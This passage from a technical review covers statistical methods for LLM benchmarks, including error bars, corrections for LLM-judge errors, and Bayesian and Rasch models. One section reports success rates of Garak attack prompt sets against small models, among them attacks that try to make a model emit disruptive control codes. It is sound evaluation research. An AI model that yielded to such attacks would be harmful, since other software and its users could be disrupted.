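Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small gaps harder to detect. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of items needed by 2.11. An evaluator can reduce this number by choosing in advance to test only a few pairs, such as a new model against its predecessor. Choosing the pairs after seeing the scores raises the risk of false positives again, so tools such as *evalci* (2026) correct for every pair.

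*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how the corrected tests can also produce a range of plausible ranks for each model. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and three are significantly worse, its rank lies between 3rd and 7th. A popular shortcut is to resample the items many times and record how the ranks change. In the paper's simulations, intervals made this way contained the true ranks about 66% of the time when some models were tied, compared with 98% for intervals based on corrected tests.

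None of these corrections accounts for an evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops when the order looks clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports simulations of six equally good models on 2,000 items, with the ranking checked 200 times as results came in. Holm's method was wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the test it used. With only one check, at a planned point, the error rate was below 4%.

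Khosravi and Huo's alternative remains valid however often anyone checks the results. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, on each test item, bets part of it that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model isn't better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Khosravi and Huo then consider every possible order of the models. For each order, they average the money of all the gamblers who bet against it, and rule the order out when the average reaches 20 units. They report only what all the remaining orders have in common. This method was wrong in 1.6% of the simulations.

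It can also save work, because testing of a model can stop once its rank is clear enough. Using stored MMLU results for 395 models, Khosravi and Huo needed only 6.2% of the answers in a full evaluation to determine whether each model belonged in the top three. Ordering strong models took much longer. Halfway through MMLU, the method had confirmed only half of the true differences among the top twenty.

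### Whether the items are a random sample

Intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the items are a random sample, which is rarely true. Benchmark developers write questions themselves, collect them from exams or keep the ones that current models often get wrong.

Adding more items doesn't correct a biased selection. Suppose a model can solve 70% of all the relevant questions, but the developers are twice as likely to keep a question it fails as one it solves. Its expected score is then 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or 54%. Increasing the number of items from 200 to 20,000 cuts the standard error from 3.5 points to 0.35, but the interval narrows around 54% instead of 70%. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a similar two-to-one selection and notes that the selected data alone can't reveal the bias.

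Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because a selection of questions that lowers both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. But if developers removed the questions that one model could solve, that model and others like it would be disadvantaged.

Even without bias, the standard error depends on which population the items are meant to represent. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt templates. When they treated all 570,000 combinations of question and template as independent, nearly every model had a clear rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, many ranks overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth, although the average scores were the same. The first analysis supports claims only about the questions and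 templates in the test. Claims about new subjects require the second analysis and the assumption that those subjects resemble the tested ones.

An evaluator can avoid the assumption by making a narrower claim. Kotawala notes that if only the items in the benchmark matter, the gap between two models is a fixed number and needs no test, although the evaluator must still allow for variation between runs. An evaluator who can't afford to run a whole benchmark can run a randomly chosen subset, which really is a random sample of that benchmark.

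A company can make the assumption true by sampling its own data at random. If it draws 500 customer emails at random from last month's 50,000, the standard error correctly describes how far a model's score on the sample is likely to be from its score on all 50,000. The company then only has to judge whether next month's emails will be similar.

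## Error introduced by automated judges

The standard errors so far describe how much a score could change with different items or new runs, and they assume the grades are correct. When a language model grades the answers, its mistakes add an error that a longer benchmark doesn't remove. A judge may be consistently biased, and its verdict may change from one run to the next or when its instructions are reworded. Different judges may also disagree.

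### Verdicts that change

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked for all of these effects in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller and older models. For each of 29 questions, on topics from coding to ethics, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times in random order. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes this a harder test than most grading.

On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts on a question matched its own most common verdict. The inconsistency came mostly from a minority of questions. On eight of the 29 questions, more than a fifth of each judge's verdicts differed from its most common one.

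The two judges' most common verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. With so few questions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 88%. The 76% isn't directly comparable with the 86%, because taking the most common of 50 verdicts first removes most of the random variation. Two single runs of the same judge would agree roughly 80% of the time.

Rewording the judges' instructions changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 14% to 8% for GPT-4.1-mini. Taking a majority vote over 11 runs also helped, matching the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average.

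Repetition can't correct a consistent bias, however. GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for whichever answer came first, but GPT-4o-mini had also written the A answers, so it may have favoured its own work.

Newer judges disagree about as often on some tasks. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), recent models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen graded English translations of Pali texts. Each pair of models gave the same verdict on 81% to 86% of 300 translations, and on 75% to 82% of a harder set.

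Using several judges can average out their individual biases, but not the mistakes they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best comparable single judge. On 84 items that a specialized grading model got wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 73 times.

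### Correcting for known error rates

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the score. A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The observed rate of accepted answers combines right answers that the judge accepts with wrong answers that it fails to reject:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

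Solving for the true rate gives

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 74% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.70, or 77%. Correct answers that the judge rejected make up 7.7% of all answers, and incorrect answers that it accepted make up 4.6%, so the raw score was about 3 points too low.

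A more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, would accept about 82% of the same answers. Correcting that score for this judge's error rates also gives 77%. Evaluators who know each judge's error rates can therefore remove some of the disagreement between judges.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and here it is 0.70. The judge shrinks the gap between two models by this factor, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

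This holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models. Suppose one model is right 75% of the time and another 70%, but the weaker model's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is 0.80 for the first and 0.60 for the second. With a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, the judge accepts 72.5% of the better model's answers and 75% of the weaker one's.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

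Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also graded. Let *p* be the observed rate over *n* judged answers, *θ* the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. If people graded *m₁* right answers and *m₀* wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately given by

*SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / J²*

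As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, judging more answers reduces only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human grades.

Suppose the judge in the example graded 1,000 answers, and people graded another 200, of which 154 were right and 46 wrong. Treating the judge as perfect gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval from 71.3% to 76.7%, which ends just below the corrected score of 77.1%. The corrected score has a standard error of 3.8 points and an interval from about 70% to 85%. Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, its standard error would be 3.3 points.

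Comparisons between two corrected scores are even less certain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 human-checked examples for each of the two conditions it compared. After correction, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by *J*, so it magnifies every error when the judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Such a judge can still have high accuracy. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time, 82% of the judge's verdicts will be correct. But *J* is zero, so the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

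A corrected score below 0% or above 100% can reveal that the judge's estimated error rates are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values were above 100%. More labels wouldn't have fixed this, because the error rates were estimated on the full set of items, while the corrected scores were for easier subsets, where the judges made fewer mistakes.

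Correcting a score with the wrong error rates can also give a plausible but inaccurate result. Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on a new model that writes longer answers. If the model's true rate is 77%, the judge accepts 66% of its answers, and correcting that score with the old error rates still gives 66%.

Automated judges are especially prone to error when they evaluate agents, because agents can take very different routes through the same task. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the only cause of this difference.

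Ameur and colleagues then built a partly simulated test with four agents. The correction was off by as much as 24.5 points, even when it used the judge's exact average error rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 simulations.

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each kind of attempt takes many human labels. In another simulation, with 48 kinds of attempt, the average error was still 7.7 points with 4,800 labels. Having people check a random 12% of the attempts reduced the average error to about 2 points.

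In the random audit, the evaluator predicts each attempt's result from the judge's verdict and other information, then corrects the predictions with the human grades:

*estimate = average of [prediction + (audited / audit probability) × (human grade − prediction)]*

Here *audited* is 1 if a person checked the attempt and 0 otherwise. With an audit probability of 10%, each correction counts ten times, because it also represents about nine attempts that nobody checked. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the evaluator controls the audit probability. In the four-agent test, random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

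### Combining human grades with a judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) relies on the same idea. It starts from the human grades and adjusts them for any difference between the human-graded sample and the larger set:

*estimate = human average + λ × (judge's rate on the larger set − judge's rate on the human-graded sample)*

Suppose human graders mark 75% of the sample correct, while the judge marks 72% of the sample and 74% of the larger set correct. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate rises to 76%. A version called PPI++ chooses *λ* to minimize the estimate's variance. If the judge is useless, *λ* falls to about zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human grades.

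PPI needs no assumption about the judge's error rates. It does assume that the human-graded sample represents the answers in the larger set, so evaluators generally need new human grades for each model. For the earlier example, with 200 human grades and 1,000 judged answers, the approximate standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 3.0 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 3.8 |
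| PPI++ | 2.3 |

The correction is less precise here than estimating the model's accuracy from the human grades alone, because it uses those grades only to estimate the judge's error rates. However, evaluators can reuse the error rates for other models without more human grading, provided the rates stay the same.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined how risky that reuse is. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, where the true accuracies were known. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

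| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the judge's *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models made the wrong ranking look more certain than the raw scores did. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

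PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overestimated the lead. Across two judges and two sizes of human-graded sample, three of its four biology intervals missed the true value. Fiedler attributes this to poor judge quality. An unlucky human-graded sample may also have contributed, since PPI++ gives little weight to a judge this weak. In simulations with a true gap of 5 points, PPI++ intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time, even when the judge was poor.

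Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. These checks gave a clear warning in biology, but in mathematics the difference in *J* was not statistically significant, and reusing the error rates still produced a false gap with high confidence.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It chooses the combination that best fits both the human grades and the judge's verdicts, while keeping the judge's error rates within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-graded sample. For example, if a judge flags 18 of 20 answers that people consider unsafe, its estimated sensitivity must be between 78% and 94%.

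This constraint stops the program from choosing implausible error rates when there are few human grades. But if the limits exclude the judge's real error rates, the estimate is biased, and more data with the same limits won't remove the bias. The method recalculates its limits as human grades accumulate, but the theoretical analysis by Shen and colleagues covers only fixed error rates.

The method was tested on errors by a toxic-comment classifier and on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, a small, old chat model. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is equivalent to having about 10% more human grades. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced the average squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human grades.

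### Total evaluation error

All of these methods estimate how much a judge differs from human graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) instead measures how much a score would change if the evaluator chose a different judge, prompt or set of items. Messing calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error".

The method starts with a pilot study that tries several judges, prompts and temperatures on the same items. A statistical model then divides the variation in the verdicts into components. If *N* is the number of items, *M* the number of judges and *V* the number of prompts, the main terms are

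*SE² = σ²(item)/N + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item, judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt, judge)/(VM) + …*

The judge term covers differences in overall strictness. The item–judge term covers disagreements about particular answers, and the prompt–judge term covers wordings that affect one judge more than another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses Bayesian regression models for a similar purpose, to score models and assess the graders at the same time.

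Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges and 141 answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The largest shares of the variance in the average score were:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item–judge disagreement | 16.7% |
| Prompt–judge interaction | 12.4% |

The three terms that involve the judge made up 73% of the variance, while the prompt's wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. When Messing left out any one judge, the share from the judge terms stayed between 68% and 83%. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so most of the disagreement came from a few borderline answers.

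The usual standard error includes only the variation across items. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected standard error, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide as the usual ones.

Adding items makes this problem worse, because it shrinks the item term but not the judge term. Suppose a model's score averaged over all suitable judges and prompts is 80%, and the choice of judge and prompt adds a standard deviation of 3 points:

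| Items | Usual standard error | Full standard error | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 88% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 46% |

The estimate improves slightly with more items, but the usual interval narrows much faster than the real error shrinks. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. As the number of matches grew, the coverage of the usual 95% intervals fell, but the corrected intervals kept 95% coverage.

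Evaluators can also use the variance components to predict which change to the evaluation would help most. They put different numbers of items, judges, prompts and repeated runs into the formula and compare the resulting standard errors. For AILuminate, going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing further to five prompts and eight repeated runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. If the budget can't grow, using fewer items and more judges would cut the standard error by 9%.

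The best way to reduce error depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. In projections from a 30-item pilot, the best plan was to add items first and add prompts only when the available items ran out. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of running every item with a single prompt.

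Three judges give only a rough idea of how much judges differ in general. Messing's intervals also allow for new judges, so they are too wide for an evaluator who will always use the same panel. The intervals can't account for mistakes that all the judges share. If every judge accepts the same unsafe answers, adding judges will narrow the interval around a score that is too high, and only human grades or items with known answers can expose the error.

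## Bayesian and multilevel models of benchmark results

The usual standard error treats a benchmark score as a single average. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior and updates it with the results. A multilevel model estimates separate variation for models, items and runs, all at the same time. Both can give better intervals when data are scarce, but they depend on assumptions that evaluators need to check.

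### One score on a small benchmark

When a model answers 20 of 20 items correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20), or zero. The 95% confidence interval then contains only 100%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. With 19 right answers, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, past the maximum possible score. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from a 20-item test by the software company LangChain, in which agents spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter.

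A uniform prior, under which every accuracy is equally likely, avoids both faults. After *c* right answers to *n* items, the posterior is

*accuracy ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c)*

The Beta distribution is a family of probability curves over values from 0 to 1. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.84 to 0.999.

The Wilson interval needs no prior. It includes every possible accuracy *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, but it calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from the score. If the observed score is *s* and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

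*[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*

For 20 of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the interval methods in a simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). At 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the items (the bootstrap) also fell short of 95%, while the Bayesian and Wilson intervals came close to it even on the smallest benchmarks.

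The 92.5% is an average over weak and strong models, and the shortfall is larger for strong ones. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the usual interval on 100 items covers the true accuracy about 88% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 97%.

The main simulation favours the Bayesian interval, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that it uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide on small benchmarks, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of items grew.

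A posterior can also give the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) discuss a safety threshold of 25% in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ask whether 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as risky. If a model gets 27 of 100 items right, a uniform prior gives about a 70% probability that its true accuracy is above 25%. A regulator can then decide how high that probability must be before acting.

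The same approach gives the probability that one model is better than another. For Models C and D, which scored 70% and 64% on the same 200 items, the totals alone give about a 90% probability that Model C is better. A paired analysis, with a uniform prior over the four combinations of right and wrong answers, raises it to about 98%.

### A success probability for each item

The next step is to give every item its own probability of success. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, write this as two layers:

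*pᵢ ~ a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ*

*yᵢⱼ = 1 with probability pᵢ, and 0 otherwise*

Here *pᵢ* is the model's chance of solving item *i*, and *yᵢⱼ* is its score on that item in run *j*. The mean *μ* is its generalized accuracy, and *σ²* is the between-item variance in Miller's formula for the standard error. The two-layer model also estimates how the success probabilities are distributed.

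Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times on every item of four benchmarks. Most items on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had a success probability near 0 or 1. Many items fell in between on MMLU-Pro, IFEval (which tests instruction following) and MuSR (which tests reasoning over long stories). The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the most consistent on all four benchmarks.

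Their data also show a weakness of the two-layer model, which treats every answer as a separate draw. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B's best and worst runs differed by 2.3 points, about what Miller's formula implies for 50 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula implies a gap of about 3 points, but the gap was 18.6. Some whole runs probably went wrong, perhaps for technical reasons, and the two-layer model can't represent that.

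Repeated runs can also help find wrong answer keys. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K items where Llama 3.1 70B was almost always marked wrong but mostly gave the same answer. They checked the 18 that met their criteria and found that eight had a wrong key or an ambiguous question.

With only a few runs, an item's observed success rate is a poor estimate of its probability. If the success probabilities follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, the best estimate after *c* successes in *k* runs is

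*(c + a) / (k + a + b)*

Suppose *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 0.6, which gives an average accuracy of 70%. If the model fails an item in two out of two runs, its estimated accuracy on that item is 35%. If it fails in 20 out of 20, the estimate is 6%. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each item's estimate combines its own results with those of the other items.

The evaluator can estimate *a* and *b* from all the items together. Hariri and colleagues instead use a uniform prior for every item, which is why their score fell from 90% to 79% in the earlier 30-question example. A Beta distribution fitted to all the items would put most of the probabilities near 0 and 1 and leave the score close to 90%.

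The fitted distribution also predicts pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at an item succeed:

*pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)*

With the same *a* and *b*, the chance of success on the first attempt is 70%. After one success, it rises to 80% because the item is probably one of the easier ones. Multiplying the two gives a pass^2 of 56%.

A model fitted to a few runs per item can predict results for more attempts than were run. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to predict pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60 from five runs per item. Compared with estimates from 80 runs, their predictions had an average error of 1.4 points on 3,600 graduate-level science questions and 6.6 points on small sets of mathematics problems. A method that treats the observed success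 rates as exact had average errors of 13.7 and 14.8 points, respectively.

Small benchmarks still leave a lot of uncertainty. Tironi and colleagues' intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They recommend the standard unbiased formulas when the number of runs is at least *k*, because the fitted distribution then only adds an assumption.

### Ability and difficulty

When several models answer the same items, a statistical model can separate how good each model is from how hard each item is. The Rasch model, which PromptEval applies to prompt templates, does this with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about 2.2 at 90%. For model *i* and item *j*,

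*log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = θᵢ − βⱼ*

where *θᵢ* is now the ability of a model instead of the quality of a template, and *βⱼ* is again the item's difficulty. For two models with abilities of 0 and 1.5, the chances of success are:

| | Easy item (β = −2) | Medium item (β = 0) | Hard item (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Ability 1.5 | 97% | 82% | 38% |

The difference in ability is the same in every column, but the gap in accuracy is 9 points on the easy item and 32 on the medium one. Two models can therefore look nearly equal on an easy benchmark and far apart on a harder one.

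The Rasch model can also compare language models that were tested on different items. Suppose one language model scores 60% on an easy set and another scores 60% on a hard set. Results from other language models tested on both sets show how much harder the second set is.

A common extension, the two-parameter model, multiplies *θᵢ* − *βⱼ* by an item-specific number called the discrimination. Items with high discrimination sharply separate strong models from weak ones. If the discrimination is negative, stronger models do worse on the item, which may mean its answer key is wrong.

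Evaluators can add further effects in the same way:

*log-odds = θᵢ − βⱼ + (domain or language effect) + (prompt effect)*

A language effect, for example, might measure how much better or worse a model does in Swahili than expected from its overall ability. Each group of effects usually has a bell-shaped distribution, whose width the analysis estimates. The less the languages differ, the smaller the width and the more the analysis pulls the individual effects towards zero. The analysis produces an ability for each model, a difficulty for each item and the amount of variation in each layer, all with intervals.

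### NIST's test on 22 models

Statisticians call such equations generalized linear mixed models. NIST applied them to results from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which contains MMLU questions in several languages. It compared this approach with two simpler methods. One takes the average score and calculates its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. The other averages the scores from several runs of each item, then calculates separate standard errors for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

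On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the method with repeated runs, because it counts differences between questions as uncertainty even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple average again gave the widest intervals, followed by the method with repeated runs and then the mixed model.

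The mixed model gets this extra precision by making stronger assumptions, for instance about how difficulty varies across questions. It estimated generalized accuracy correctly in NIST's simulations, but NIST adds that this depends on specifying the model well. If the assumptions are wrong, the interval may be too narrow.

Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had higher estimated difficulty for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. But the median estimated difficulty was about the same for all three difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned, which ranged from hard undergraduate to expert level. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

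NIST used the mixed model to split the variance in the earlier example of two tasks with equal averages of about 83%. The tasks, both from BIG-Bench Hard, were "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance differed more from question to question. The penguin results were therefore closer to Model B, which always solves the same items, and the fallacy results to Model A, which has the same chance on every item. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would gain more from extra questions on the penguin task and more from extra runs on the fallacy task.

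### Models, domains and benchmarks in layers

HiBayES adds layers for domains and benchmarks. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its accuracy was 47% on coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over items would be about 78%, because reasoning items outnumber coding items more than five to one. HiBayES puts overall performance about midway between the two domains, because it treats each domain as one example of a kind of work. The midway estimate is better only for someone who does about as much coding as reasoning.

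This example doesn't support Luettgau and colleagues' claim that conventional error bars are too narrow. They compare 95% credible intervals with bars of one standard error, which cover only about 68%. The usual 95% interval for coding would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs. With over a thousand items in each domain, the extra layers make little difference to the domain scores.

A second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The multilevel analysis found the same differences on individual benchmarks as ordinary tests.

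Layers are more useful when each group has few items, because partial pooling steadies the noisiest estimates. Luettgau and colleagues say their framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their examples can't measure coverage, because they use real models whose true accuracies are unknown. The best support for the claim comes from Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small benchmarks with groups of related items, in which only a Bayesian model with a layer for the groups reached the intended coverage at every size. Clustered standard errors, Miller's correction for related items, gave lower coverage than intended when there were few data.

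One of the HiBayES decision rules can mislead when data are scarce. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose one model gets 5 of 10 items right (interval 23% to 77%) and another gets 6,000 of 10,000 (59% to 61%). They would count as equivalent under this rule, although the first could be far better or far worse. A safer method is to calculate the posterior for the difference between the models and check whether it stays within a range too small to matter in practice.

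### When repeated results vary more than chance predicts

The Rasch model predicts one probability of success for each language model on each item. If that probability is 50% and the runs are independent, ten runs will usually produce between three and seven successes. Real results are often more extreme. When Luettgau and colleagues ran models ten times on each task in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the models usually passed every time or failed every time.

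One reason is that a model may be unusually good or bad at a particular item for its overall ability. It might know the one website that answers a question, for instance, or lack the right tool to open a file. The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each pairing its own probability, scattered around the Rasch prediction *p*:

*own probability ~ Beta(κp, κ(1 − p))*

The variance of the number of successes in *n* runs is then

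*np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]*

When *κ* is very large, the term in square brackets is close to 1 and the counts vary about as much as chance predicts. When *κ* is small, they vary more, which statisticians call overdispersion. With *κ* = 1 and ten runs, the variance is 5.5 times what chance alone would produce. Ten runs on one item then provide about as much information about the model's ability as two independent results would.

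In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper, Buran and Čadek combined the Rasch and beta-binomial models. The combined model fitted results from AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents that use software tools, markedly better than the Rasch model alone. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A simpler method could therefore be enough to estimate the order of the agents, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether two neighbouring agents really differ.

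Buran and Čadek use a single *κ* for the whole benchmark, although language models differ in how consistent they are. Model A would need a very large *κ*, and Model B would need one close to zero. A shared value in between would overstate the uncertainty in Model A's results and understate it in Model B's.

### Grouping similar prompts

In a reading test, the evaluator knows which questions belong to the same passage. In other benchmarks, some prompts are near-copies of each other but nobody has labelled them. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, proposed a way to find such groups and correct for them:

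1. Convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar prompts have similar numbers.
2. Draw a possible number of groups from a broad prior and sort the prompts into that many groups by similarity.
3. Assume that all the prompts in a group have the same probability of success, with a uniform prior, and estimate it from the results.
4. Average the groups' probabilities, giving each group the same weight.
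5. Repeat this thousands of times and give more weight to the groupings that explain the results better.

Weighting groups equally can greatly change a score. Suppose a safety test contains 12 rewordings of one attack, which succeeds 90% of the time, and three other attacks, which each succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 74% over prompts but 30% over the four groups.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that searches language models for security weaknesses. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts, and they ran each prompt 25 times on two small, old models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Compared with methods that ignore groups, theirs cut the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. They also estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

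One set of attacks tries to make a model output control codes that can disrupt other software. The estimated success rates on this set, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | 31% (22–40) | 21% (13–28) |
| Groups found automatically | 26% (24–28) | 24% (24–24) |
| Groups labelled by people | 20% (20–20) | 23% (23–24) |

Mamba looks much more vulnerable than Pythia in the first row, about as vulnerable in the second and slightly less vulnerable in the third. The choice of groups thus affects the conclusion more than the uncertainty within any row suggests.

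The grouped intervals are also surprisingly narrow. If the prompts are partly redundant, grouping them should widen the intervals. They are narrow because they cover only the variation between runs and the uncertainty about the number of groups. They don't account for other kinds of attack that the benchmark could have included. When Llewellyn and colleagues put every prompt in its own group, their Bayesian model gave Mamba an interval of only 31% to 32%. The intervals are therefore suitable for these attacks but too narrow for attacks in general. Covering new kinds of attack would require another layer in the model that treats the groups as a sample from a wider population.

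### How the assumptions can fail

Priors matter most when there is little data. In the HiBayES analysis of coding and reasoning, the prior makes it unlikely that a domain differs from the shared average by more than about 0.2 in log-odds. The two domains were actually each about 0.9 from the midpoint between them. With thousands of items, the data outweighed the prior, but the data from a small benchmark might not.

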